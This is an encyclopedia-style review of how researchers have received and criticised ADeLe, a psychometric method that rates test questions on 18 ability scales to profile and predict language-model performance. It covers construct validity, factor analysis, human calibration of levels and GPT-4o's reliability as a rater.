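# Reception and criticism of Kyllonen and Hernández-Orallo's ability-scale approach to evaluating AI

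## What ADeLe does and who has responded to it

ADeLe, short for Annotated Demand Levels, is a method for evaluating artificial intelligence, mainly large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It borrows from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. Evaluators first rate how much each test question requires of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. They then use a model's right and wrong answers to infer how much of each the model has. A team of 26 researchers introduced the method in a preprint in March 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. The team includes José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia and Cambridge who has long worked on measuring machine intelligence, and Patrick Kyllonen of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation. The name ADeLe also refers to the team's set of 16,108 rated questions.

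ADeLe addresses a weakness of benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which developers compare their models. A benchmark usually yields one number, the share of right answers. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that scored 79.8% on problems from an American mathematics competition. That score does not show which problems the model will solve, even when one is plainly easy and another very hard, and it is a poor guide to how the model will do on other mathematics tests. It also does not explain the model's failures. A wrong answer in chemistry may come from a gap in chemistry knowledge or a slip in arithmetic, and an average score does not distinguish the two.

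A model's average score also depends on the mix of questions. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, answered 62% of one set of science questions correctly. If an evaluator padded that set with copies of its hardest questions, the score would fall below 40%, though the model had not changed. Zhou and colleagues therefore distinguish performance, which depends on both the model and the test, from ability, which they treat as a property of the model alone.

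### From rubrics to predictions

ADeLe starts with 18 scales. The team adapted the cognitive ones from an earlier taxonomy that draws on human psychology, animal cognition and AI research, and added the rest.

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | Attention and scan; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; calibrating knowns and unknowns; mind modelling and social cognition; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatio-physical reasoning |
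| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unlikely it is that the question has appeared elsewhere); volume (how long a competent human would need) |

Each scale has a rubric with a general description, a description of every level from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high), and three example questions per level. The same question can rate high on one scale and zero on another. In a classic test of social understanding, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. This question may be level 4 for mind modelling and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

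The team then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to apply the rubrics. They gave it one rubric and one question at a time and told it to reason step by step before choosing a whole number from 0 to 5. This produced 289,944 ratings. Five authors rated a sample by hand and arrived at similar levels. Automatic rating makes the method practical for any new benchmark, but every later step depends on how one model interprets the rubrics.

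ADeLe takes its questions from existing benchmarks. The team looked mainly in the 2024 proceedings of six AI conferences and kept benchmarks on which models of about GPT-4's level scored below 75%. Answers had to be short and objectively checkable. The team sampled up to 500 questions per task, for a total of 21,996, and used language models to screen out those that looked wrong, subjective, ambiguous or hard to grade. This left 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. One table on the project page, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, gives a total of 16,308, but its counts for the individual tasks add up to 16,108.

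About a third of the battery comes from MMLU-Pro, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and almost a fifth concerns dates and the order of events. Most of the benchmarks don't require social cognition or spatial reasoning, so scores on those two scales are based on much less material than scores on scales such as scientific knowledge. Zhou and colleagues themselves urge caution about the social-cognition results, which come from only about 300 questions.

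The ratings can show what a benchmark requires before any model has answered it. One set of civil-service exam questions, which its makers present as a test of logical reasoning, also made considerable demands on nearly all the other scales. Several tests of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could barely distinguish a good model from a better one.

To profile a model, evaluators run it on the whole battery (or on a reduced version of 6,179 questions) and have language models grade the answers. The team did this for 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The weakest, Babbage-002, got 10% of the questions right, and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, got 84%. All 15 predate the preprint, so readers can learn little from their profiles about the models people use at the end of 2026.

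For each scale, the evaluators plot the model's success rate against the level of demand and fit a falling curve. The ability score is the level of demand at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. The 18 scores make up the model's ability profile.

The levels of the knowledge scales roughly follow schooling. On the natural sciences scale, level 1 corresponds to elementary school, 2 to middle school, 3 to high school, 4 to undergraduate study and 5 to graduate study. A model with a score of 4 has an even chance of correctly answering questions that need undergraduate science, as long as their other demands don't exceed level 4. Its chances are better at level 3 and worse at level 5.

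So a model that scores 4 gets about half of undergraduate-level science questions wrong, and the score doesn't show which ones. Anyone who needs a model to be right nine times out of ten has to look at the part of the curve for easier questions. The model will also answer some graduate-level questions correctly. Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 on this scale. The question ratings stop at 5, but some models score higher because they answer more than half of the hardest questions correctly, so their fitted curves fall to one half only beyond the end of the scale.

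A model's ADeLe scores also depend only on its own answers, not on how other models perform, because the difficulty of each question comes from rubrics. Psychometricians commonly use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates question difficulty and test-takers' ability together from many people's answers. With this method, adding new test-takers can shift everyone's estimates. That matters much more for AI models, which developers replace every few months, than for people, whose abilities as a population change slowly.

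The last step is to predict whether a model will succeed at a task. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities and a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because it has only 2 of the second ability and the task demands 4. In practice, the team found it better to train an assessor, a small separate program that learns from a model's past results which combinations of demands lead to failure. Its inputs are the task's 18 demand levels and the chance that a guess would be wrong (75% for a question with four options). Its advantage over two rival predictors was largest on benchmarks absent from its training data, the case that matters most to someone about to use a model for something new.

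### The authors, and Kyllonen's place among them

Lexin Zhou, now at Princeton, is the first author and Hernández-Orallo the last. They and Xing Xie of Microsoft Research Asia are the corresponding authors for the *Nature* version. Most of the other authors work at Cambridge, the Universitat Politècnica de València or Microsoft, and a few work at other universities and institutes. Manuel Cebrian, a co-author from the Spanish National Research Council, has since died, and the team has dedicated the project page to him. Funding came from a Microsoft grant programme, Spanish and European public funds, and a scholarship funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy. OpenAI gave the team research access to several of the models tested.

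Kyllonen and Jiyun Zu are the two authors from ETS. An early version of the preprint lists Kyllonen last of 25 authors, a place that often goes to a senior member of a team. The version that Zhou and colleagues posted on 16 March 2025, a week after the first, lists him 23rd of 26, as does the paper in *Nature*. He was not among the five authors who rated questions by hand. His interest in the subject predates ADeLe, since the preprint cites an earlier paper on psychometrics and adaptive testing for AI that he and Zu wrote with others. These details don't establish how much of the design is his, and it would be a mistake to credit the method mainly to him or to any two people.

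Others seem to have made the public case for ADeLe. Hernández-Orallo's home page, *José Hernández-Orallo*, lists talks about it at the machine-learning conference EurIPS and elsewhere, along with his appointment to the scientific panel of the European Union's AI Office. In the *ADELE technical blog*, the team defends its decision to define abilities in advance instead of extracting them statistically from test results.

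### The reception since March 2025

The first responses came from people connected to the work. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance*, an announcement that preceded the *Nature* publication, presents ADeLe as a way to predict how models will perform on unfamiliar tasks. The Effective Altruism Forum post *recent progress on the science of evaluations* reviews the preprint favourably. Its writer discloses being a secondary author of the paper, acknowledges that this probably biases the judgement, and thanks Zhou for comments on the draft. Both pieces help explain the method, but neither is independent evidence that it works.

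Outside the team, discussion has come largely from people who write about AI safety and forecasting, and it has been friendly. The most favorable response came in a survey of the field at the end of 2025. Its writer liked ADeLe best among the newer ways of evaluating models and counted it among the three measures of progress that least deserve distrust, but warned readers against deferring to any such measure. The survey had a tie to the team, since Zhou had run tests for it without pay. The writer added that developers had not yet begun to tune their models to ADeLe, but only because hardly anyone knew of it. Publication in *Nature* a few months later must have made it better known, and so made such tuning more likely.

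In the supplement to the *Nature* version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) add several analyses that were not in the early preprint. They repeat the rating with two other language models and compare their scales with rival taxonomies, including Bloom's well-known classification of educational goals. They also examine the effect of disturbing the ratings and apply the method to 20 further benchmarks of "reasoning". These additions address the doubts that a sceptical reader of the preprint would have raised first.

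A second round of announcements accompanied the *Nature* paper. Microsoft's *ADeLe* repeats the complaint that benchmarks don't explain failures or reliably predict results on new tasks. The Valencia university's press release, AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, names seven institutions and includes ETS only among the "other institutions". In November 2026 VRAIN (2026), the Valencian institute where Hernández-Orallo works, reported that he had won Spain's national prize for computing. The Spanish computing society and the BBVA Foundation awarded it for his scientific career, not for this method in particular.

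Other people have begun to use the scores. In 2026 a group of policy analysts plotted the profiles of 21 models against their release dates and found steady growth on every scale. The analysts accept the framework but raise some of the most specific reservations about it, mainly about how it handles questions that are difficult in several ways at once. To compare the models with people, they used data from a follow-up project that tries to tie ADeLe's levels to the abilities of the world's population. The follow-up team shared the data with them, but the analysts judged the extrapolation to all of humanity too fragile to use and compared the models with 13- and 14-year-old school pupils instead. Briefer comments on forums recommend ADeLe. One commenter, replying to a complaint that benchmark scores have no natural unit, suggested it as a remedy and likened it to an IQ test rather than a school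 exam.

Criticism that names ADeLe appears to be sparse, and a good part of it comes from users who broadly like the method or from the team's own list of limitations. Critics have written much more about benchmarks, language models as raters, and the use of human psychological concepts to study machines. Much of that criticism also applies to ADeLe, but the critics were writing about other work and rarely consider what the ADeLe team did to address these problems.

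## Whether scales drawn from human abilities fit language models

ADeLe mostly measures abilities that psychologists first described in people. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues trace this practice back to everyday language. People coined words such as "smart" and "shy" to explain and predict one another's behaviour. More than a century ago, psychologists began to turn such words into constructs, meaning abilities or traits that they infer from behaviour because they can't observe them directly. Decades of testing then produced taxonomies of constructs. The dominant taxonomy of abilities is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which puts a general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow tasks at the bottom.

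Zhou and colleagues explain that they started from a list of 14 capabilities that combined CHC and an older human taxonomy with ideas from animal cognition and AI research. Other researchers had already written a rubric for the list, but it recorded only whether a task needed each capability. The ADeLe team kept seven of the 14, dropped those that make no sense for text models (such as auditory processing), divided the seven into 11 finer scales and replaced the yes-or-no ratings with levels. One of the scales they added was volume, because ten easy sums in one question are harder to get entirely right than one, though they require no more quantitative reasoning.

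Zhou and colleagues deliberately left out some well-established human constructs. In their preprint, they judge that "reasoning" and "comprehension" are meaningful for machines, but that "working memory" and "processing speed" are "not very insightful for AI systems". They wanted scales that people can understand and that help explain the behaviour of both humans and machines.

### The objection from human constructs

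Freiesleben (2026), a philosopher in Munich, states the opposing worry most carefully in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. The paper is about benchmarks in general and does not name or cite ADeLe, so its argument applies to ADeLe only by extension.

In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the nomological network, the set of relations that gives a construct its meaning. On their account, researchers define reasoning by what it does and doesn't correlate with, rather than by a single test. People who reason well should do well at continuing number sequences and at logical syllogisms, and should tend to have good working memory, but how well they reason should be largely unrelated to their emotional intelligence. A test of reasoning is valid to the extent that its scores show this pattern.

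When a person scores high on a reasoning test, others can reasonably expect that person to do well at other things too, because a century of research on humans links the score to them. None of that research concerns language models. A model might get the same score because its training text contained similar questions, or because it exploits patterns that people don't notice, and the other expectations could then all be wrong. Calling the score "reasoning" would lead readers to assume things about the model that nobody has established.

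Freiesleben cites a 1990 paper by Kyllonen and Raymond Christal, *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?!*, for the link between reasoning and working memory in humans. ADeLe has scales for reasoning but none for working memory, so its users cannot check whether that link holds in models. It might not, since Freiesleben mentions studies suggesting that a language model can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. In such a case, researchers have to decide whether the test is poor or whether "reasoning" means something different for machines.

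Freiesleben still recommends starting from human theory, since readers will understand the words in their human sense anyway, and he accepts that the network for language models may differ. ADeLe's starting point broadly follows this advice, but it mostly lacks the next step, which is to check across many models whether related abilities rise and fall together and unrelated ones don't. Zhou and colleagues report moderate correlations between their scales and take these as a sign that the abilities may be distinct. But those correlations are between the demands of questions. They show that a question can require much of one ability and little of another, but not whether the abilities vary separately across models.

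There is some evidence that scales drawn from human abilities fit language models. In the 15 models the team tested, scores on the knowledge scales depended mainly on model size, while scores for reasoning, abstraction and social cognition were higher in models trained to work through problems at length before answering. This pattern would be hard to explain if all the scales measured the same thing. The evidence is still modest because the sample was small and the models were closely related. They came from three developers, and many were different sizes of the same model.

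The preprint goes further than this evidence when it describes the method as allowing "causal" explanation, in which a model fails because one of its abilities falls short of what the task demands. Freiesleben considers this kind of account, which requires a construct to really exist and to cause the test results, and finds it hard to defend for language models. Researchers who study the internal workings of models have so far identified mechanisms mostly for narrow things such as addition or facts about a place, not for anything as broad as reasoning. It seems safer to treat ADeLe's explanations as descriptions of which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong.

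### Why the team did not extract abilities from the data

An evaluator who distrusts human categories could try to derive the abilities from the models' results. The standard tool is factor analysis, which identifies groups of tests on which the same test-takers do well or badly. The evaluator then treats each group as a sign of an underlying ability. In an essay promoting the ability-scale approach, the ADeLe team argue that factor analysis needs a stable population of test-takers and a wide enough range of tests, and that AI evaluation has neither.

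The first requirement matters because factor analysis detects an ability through differences in scores. If every model of a generation can do something, or none can, the analysis will not find that ability. A year later, models in the next generation may differ in it, and a new factor would then appear. As for the second requirement, psychologists needed decades to assemble a suitably broad set of tests for people, and nobody has done the same for AI.

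The team support their case with three studies that disagree on the number of factors behind language models' performance. Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), David Ilić found a single general factor, and Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI found two, using a closely related technique mostly on benchmarks of reasoning and mathematics. The team add that it is inconsistent to credit language models with one to three abilities while also calling those abilities "jagged", meaning strong in some places and surprisingly weak in others.

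An outside account, Kearns's (2025) Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, largely supports them. Kearns notes that Burnell's three-factor model covered only 29 language models and fitted the data poorly by the usual standards of social science. Kearns also doubts that language models form a statistical population, partly because companies tend to release only the ones that do well in internal tests. The factors may be partly illusory, since they often stand in for model size. Burnell's comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

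Ilić and Gilles Gignac tried to fit the results of 591 language models to abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence, but could not get an acceptable fit. They instead found a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variation, and a second factor that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge. This is direct but weak evidence that human ability categories don't fit language models neatly. The evidence is weak because Ilić and Gignac assigned benchmarks to abilities based on the benchmarks' descriptions, and the ADeLe team has shown that benchmarks often measure something other than what their descriptions suggest.

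Kearns also improved factor analysis by building model size into the statistics. His version fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis and predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than a rival approach based on size. Evaluators therefore have options besides fixed human scales and unstable factors.

Fixed scales solve the problem of the changing population, but the instability of factor analysis doesn't justify choosing these 18 scales in particular. One of the paper's secondary authors has acknowledged that the approach assumes that a universal set of abilities exists, that existing research covers it well, and that highly advanced AI will not have some wholly alien ability that nobody thought to include. Scales fixed in advance cannot reveal such an ability, except perhaps indirectly, through successes and failures that the profile doesn't predict.

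### How much the choice of scales matters

The team's main justification for their list is that it predicts which questions a model will get right. They measure this with the AUROC, which is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues compare their scales with three alternatives:

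- Bloom's taxonomy sorts educational goals into six levels, from knowledge to evaluation.
- Miller and Tang's taxonomy describes six kinds of work that people give to language models, such as summarising and reviewing.
- "Generic difficulty" is simply GPT-4o's answer when asked how hard a question is on a scale from 1 to 5.

GPT-4o produced the ratings in every case, and the same type of predictor was trained on them. The figures below are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the stronger ones.

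| What the predictor receives | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set of ADeLe ratings | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| ADeLe ratings merged into 11 | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| Bloom plus generic difficulty | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |
| Miller and Tang plus generic difficulty | 0.757 | 0.723 | 0.711 |
| Generic difficulty alone | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
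| Bloom alone | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.582 |
| Miller and Tang alone | 0.659 | 0.594 | 0.558 |

(The supplement's captions appear to swap the labels "task" and "benchmark" for the rival taxonomies. The columns here follow the ADeLe figures that the captions give for comparison.)

ADeLe outperforms the alternatives in every comparison. However, its lead over generic difficulty, a single crude number from GPT-4o, falls from about 0.11 on familiar tasks to about 0.05 on new benchmarks, a surprisingly small gap given ADeLe's full set of ratings. The other alternatives were also not very strong, because Bloom's taxonomy was written for teachers and Miller and Tang's describes types of work, and neither was meant to predict whether a machine will answer correctly. A fairer comparison would use another detailed list of abilities, ideally one that draws less on human psychology, but the supplement doesn't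 include one.

The second row bears on how finely the scales need to divide abilities. The team merged related scales by taking the highest rating in each group, so the three scales for metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking and knowledge) became one. This reduced the inputs from 19 to 11, counting the chance of guessing in both totals. The merged set performed slightly worse on familiar tasks and negligibly worse on new benchmarks. Even six inputs gave 0.742 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues respond that the most useful inputs differ between families of models, so a short list chosen for today's models could work poorly for others. That is a reasonable argument for keeping all 18 scales, but it doesn't show that each corresponds to a separate ability.

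The ADeLe team have since played down the choice of list, writing in their essay that the initial taxonomy is "not that relevant" provided that evaluators build predictive models on it and select the dimensions that matter. This is hard to reconcile with the poor results for Bloom and for Miller and Tang, unless they mean a choice among reasonably detailed lists of abilities. It also weakens the case for the names of the scales. If several taxonomies would predict about equally well, good prediction cannot show that "critical thinking" or "mind modelling" correctly describes what a model has.

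The team compare their approach with the OECD's capability indicators, which use a different taxonomy and rely on experts to assign levels to AI systems. They consider their own use of test results much more robust, but accept that the OECD's approach is simpler and may suit policymakers. They criticise two other proposals more strongly. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence with the CHC categories and compute a percentage from them, and Google DeepMind published another cognitive taxonomy in March 2026. The team write that both lack general scales and therefore cannot explain or predict well. They report no experiment to support this claim, so for now it is best read as an untested prediction.

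### The claim that AI can reason "only up to a point"

The use of human terms matters most in the team's best-known conclusion, that AI can reason, but "only up to a point". Zhou and colleagues based this conclusion on 20 further sets of questions that researchers have used to argue about reasoning. They rated what the questions demand and compared the ratings with published results.

They found that the two sides had often been talking about different levels of difficulty. Optimists relied on sets such as GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems at the low end of the reasoning scales, where near-perfect scores were common by 2025. Pessimists pointed to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, most of which are at level 4 or 5. A DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters solved 61.8% of the easier problems in a set called OlymMATH and 13.3% of the harder ones, results that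 could support either camp. The easier problems cluster around level 3 for reasoning and the harder ones around level 4, so the drop is about what one would expect if the model's ability lies between the two.

The difficulty of other sets has little to do with reasoning. GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions that companies often cite as evidence of reasoning, mainly demands knowledge, and its reasoning levels centre on 3. The harder version of GPQA even has slightly fewer questions at reasoning level 4. The team explain the results of *The Illusion of Thinking* similarly. In that widely publicised 2025 paper, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues found that models' performance collapses on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi as the number of pieces grows. On ADeLe's scales, the puzzles' reasoning demands stay at roughly 2 to 4 while volume rises, and the team conclude that the models failed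 mostly because the puzzles became longer.

The analysis makes a persuasive case that a label such as "reasoning" does not guarantee that a test covers a useful range of reasoning, and anyone who cites a score should look at the questions behind it. It is less conclusive about the models, because it mostly fits an explanation to existing results. Showing that volume caused the collapse on the puzzles would require varying length and reasoning separately. The team acknowledge that questions that demand much reasoning and little else are difficult to write, and that their battery contains only a few. The supposed point at which a model's reasoning fails therefore comes largely from questions that it could also have failed for other reasons.

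A graded claim reduces one kind of anthropomorphism by discouraging people from concluding that a model reasons like a mathematician because it can do school arithmetic, or that it doesn't reason at all because it failed an olympiad. But it still rests on the assumption that models have some amount of the same abilities as people. The ADeLe team themselves liken the limits of AI to the varying reasoning abilities of humans and animals. Numbers may make the assumption harder to notice, since a score of 3.8 for logical reasoning looks like a measurement of something already known to exist. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the model correctly answers about half of the text questions that GPT-4o rates at a certain level for reasoning and no higher for anything else.

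### What a level means in human terms

The original rule of thumb ties each level on a scale to the share of the world's population that would correctly answer questions at that level. If p is that share and B is a fixed number called the base, the level is L = log_B(√B / p). The team assumed a base of 10, so each step up means a tenth as many people succeed: about 32% at level 1, 3% at level 2, 0.3% at level 3, and roughly one person in 32,000 at level 5.

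These figures look doubtful when applied to particular scales. Level 3 on the natural sciences scale, for example, corresponds to high-school knowledge, and it is hard to believe that only three people in a thousand could answer a typical question at that level.

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tried to replace the assumption with data. Several of them, including Zhou and Hernández-Orallo, also worked on ADeLe, so the paper is a follow-up rather than an outside check. They collected text questions with known human success rates from five sources, including the international school studies PISA and TIMSS and a public set of reasoning tests called ICAR. They rated the questions with ADeLe's rubrics. No test has sampled the whole world, so they asked language models to estimate the success rate among all of humanity from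 the test-takers' success rate and a description of who took the test.

Romero and colleagues tested whether language models can make such adjustments by having them estimate a full sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as younger participants. On ICAR, the best model's estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the true rates, compared with about 0.95 for the subgroup's unadjusted rates. On TIMSS, which covers many countries, the correlation was only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted rates. The adjustment thus made the estimates worse on the more international test, which is a bad sign for a method meant to cover the whole world. Romero and colleagues also found that errors grew with cultural distance, and they warn that the scales could end up treating Western schooling as the universal standard of difficulty.

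If one accepts their estimates anyway, the base varies widely between scales. It is about 32 for volume, 17 for attention, 7 for metacognition and 5 for knowledge. For comprehension and expression, and for spatial reasoning, it is close to 1, which means that questions at higher levels were hardly more difficult for people. For social cognition, higher-level questions were easier for people, probably because there were too few questions. On these figures, going up two levels would cut the number of people who could answer a question by a factor of about a thousand on the volume scale, but would hardly change it on the comprehension scale. Scores of 4 on both scales therefore do not show that a model is equally far ahead of people in both.

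The policy analysts who found this extrapolation too fragile based their own comparison with school pupils on 183 TIMSS questions with known international success rates. They used these rates to construct imaginary pupils. The median pupil correctly answers every question that at least half of real pupils got right and fails the rest, while a stronger pupil also answers questions that only a fifth of real pupils got right. The analysts then calculated the imaginary pupils' ability profiles from these answers in the same way as for a model.

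This construction avoids guessing about people nobody has tested and gives readers a comparison they can picture, but its imaginary pupils are a simplification. Real pupils miss some easy questions and get some hard ones right, and a pupil who is good at algebra may be poor at biology. The construction ranks everyone in a single order from weakest to strongest, which a profile of 18 separate abilities is supposed to avoid. The data also supported a comparison for only seven of the analysts' ten groups of scales.

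### What to check before relying on a scale

An ADeLe score with a human name is best read alongside the scale's rubric, as a claim about how the model performs on certain questions. To interpret a report that a model has strong "mind modelling", readers need to know what the questions were, how many there were, and whether they also made heavy demands on other abilities. Inferring anything beyond such questions, for instance that the model will understand an upset customer, requires separate evidence.

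Comparisons with people need more care because they depend on which people took the test, whether their results are real or estimated by a language model, and which logarithm base the scale uses. The formula matters too, because Romero and colleagues also propose a simpler version, L = −log_B(p), under which level 1 means that 10% of people succeed instead of 32%. Until someone calibrates the scales on broader human data, it is safer to compare two models on the same scale than to compare one model's levels on different scales or to convert any level into the share of all people who would succeed.

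## Whether a language model can rate what a task demands

Every ability score in ADeLe depends on the demand levels, and GPT-4o assigned all of them, about 290,000. Zhou and colleagues used the May 2024 version and set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. They think the three example questions per level did much to make GPT-4o good at assigning levels.

Using a language model to rate questions saves human work. The authors who rated questions by hand usually needed 30 to 60 minutes for 50 questions on a single scale. At that pace, one person would need roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours to rate the whole battery once. Evaluators can also reuse the ratings for every model they test. For a new benchmark, Zhou and colleagues estimate that the human work takes from several hours to a few days, mostly to prepare the questions and interpret the results.

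### What the ratings suggest about benchmarks

Microsoft also presents the ratings as a way to diagnose existing benchmarks and design better ones. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions ADeLe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the finding that many benchmarks don't measure exactly what they are supposed to and recommends caution in interpreting their scores.

In an essay promoting the method, the ADeLe team give 14 benchmarks a percentage for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers intend. They compare the abilities that the makers claim to test with those that the ratings indicate. A benchmark can fall short by covering too narrow a range of levels on a claimed ability, or by also requiring abilities that its makers never mentioned. The essay gives no formula, but its figures fit a simple ratio:

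validity = abilities both claimed and measured ÷ all abilities claimed or measured

SciBench, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, scores highest, at 40%, which would be two abilities out of five. Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, scores 33%, and the chemistry benchmark ChemLLMBench scores 25%. MMLU-Pro and the mathematics part of LiveBench score 17% each. The other nine score 0%. They include questions from two American admissions tests (the SAT and the LSAT), a set of medical calculations and three tests of reasoning about time.

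A score of 0% means that no ability appears on both lists, but a test with that score can still demand plenty of the claimed ability if all its questions are at a similar level. A benchmark that measures its one claimed ability well would get only 20% if it also drew on four others.

The percentages also depend on how the team translated the makers' claims into ADeLe's terms. The makers of TimeQA, one of the tests at 0%, say it measures reasoning about events in time, for which ADeLe has no scale. The essay's entry for TimeQA instead lists quantitative and logical reasoning and everyday knowledge, but another team might have chosen differently. Some samples are also very small, such as the 33 questions from LiveBench's data-analysis set and the 56 from its reasoning set, so a level may be missing only because the battery includes so few questions.

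The diagnosis depends most on GPT-4o's ratings. If GPT-4o tended to choose middle levels, benchmarks would appear to cover a narrower range of levels than they do. If it overestimated how much knowledge a question requires, reasoning tests would appear to depend on knowledge more than they do.

### How closely people and GPT-4o agree

The team's main evidence for the model's ratings is a comparison with human judgement. They sampled 50 questions for each of the 18 scales, with at least three from every level, for a total of 900 rating tasks. Five team members shared the work, and three of them rated each question independently. When their ratings differed by two levels or more, they met and discussed the question until they reached a consensus. They settled smaller differences by majority vote.

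Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index called rWG:

rWG = 1 − s² / σ²

Here s² is the variance of the ratings that a question received, and σ² is the variance one would expect if annotators picked levels at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and researchers generally regard 0.7 as good. (The preprint once calls the figures for GPT-4o Spearman correlations, but its methods section and the later supplement both identify them as rWG.)

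The human annotators' agreement with one another averaged 0.83 before their discussion. It was lowest for knowledge of the social sciences (0.70) and the applied sciences (0.73). GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators' eventual consensus averaged 0.86 and was lowest for the applied sciences (0.75). GPT-4o's higher average is less impressive than it sounds, because a consensus removes some individual mistakes.

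These are good results by the usual standard, but the index is lenient. With six levels, σ² is about 2.9, so two annotators who differed by one level on every question would still score at least 0.83. GPT-4o and the humans often chose the same level, but the average alone can't rule out frequent errors of one level. Some of the agreement was also easy to reach. For spatial reasoning, GPT-4o's rating and the consensus rating were both 0 on 29 of the 50 questions.

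The study is weakest for the hardest questions, which matter most for the scores of strong models. A scale could have as few as three questions at the top level, and the annotators report that some questions were beyond their expertise. They also mention cultural differences, misread terms and probable tiredness. All five annotators were authors, and the team had revised the rubrics over several rounds of trials with people and language models. Outsiders who had only the rubrics might agree less, and nobody has reported testing this.

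### Consistent ratings can still be wrong

This human comparison was the preprint's direct evidence about the ratings. The *Nature* supplement repeats the agreement figures without new human annotators, but it adds three checks: ratings by other language models, a study of disagreements, and a test of whether the order of answer options matters.

Zhou and colleagues reshuffled the options in 200 randomly chosen multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o rate them again. Reordering the options should not change what a question demands, and the ratings usually changed little, with agreement between the two sets averaging 0.92. Agreement was lowest for everyday knowledge, at 0.74, so ratings on that scale deserve extra caution. The test does not show whether rewording a question would change its rating, or whether making a question harder would raise it.

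Such stability also doesn't show that the levels are correct. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, give an example from another field. They used a large language model from the Qwen family to rate 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on regulating AI, whose writers had also answered survey questions. The model rated each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights, and the importance of explainable AI. Its ratings were almost identical across five runs, with intraclass correlations (where 1 means perfect consistency) above 0.99. But they correlated only weakly with the same people's survey answers, at 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability.

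The study did not test ADeLe, and the comparison has limits. People may write one thing in a public submission and report another in a survey, and Batzdorfer and Santagiustina attribute much of the gap to this difference. An ADeLe annotator can read the whole question. The ADeLe team also compared their ratings with human judgement, which is a stronger check than repeated runs of one model. But people and a language model can make the same mistake, for example by assuming that a question full of technical terms requires advanced knowledge when the answer is obvious from the options.

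Checking for mistakes that raters share requires evidence other than more ratings. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the levels have no ground truth and that humans are not the gold standard, and they cite successful prediction as further support. Since the levels are supposed to reflect how many people would answer correctly, researchers can also check them against human results. The estimates by Romero and colleagues, though shaky, already cast doubt on the levels for comprehension and spatial reasoning.

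### GPT-4o as both annotator and test subject

GPT-4o rated the questions and was also one of the 15 models the team tested, so its ratings could be circular. It might rate a question as demanding because the question is hard for GPT-4o, rather than because of anything the rubric describes. Its ratings would then predict its own failures especially well, and its ability profile would partly reflect its own estimates of its limits. This concern is reasonable because GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models.

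Zhou and colleagues' best answer in the supplement is to repeat the ratings with other annotators. They used DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller one from Meta, neither of which was among the models tested. The table compares the annotators on their agreement with the human consensus and on the AUROC of assessors trained on their ratings.

| Annotator | Agreement with humans (rWG) | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
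|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.739 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.803 | 0.764 | 0.714 |

(The supplement gives Llama's average agreement as 0.74, but the 18 figures behind it average 0.77.)

GPT-4o remained the most predictable model on familiar tasks when either of the other two annotators rated the questions. Its AUROC was 0.876 with DeepSeek-V3's ratings and 0.882 with its own. Its predictability therefore can't come mainly from rating its own test, which is strong evidence against the simplest version of the circularity objection.

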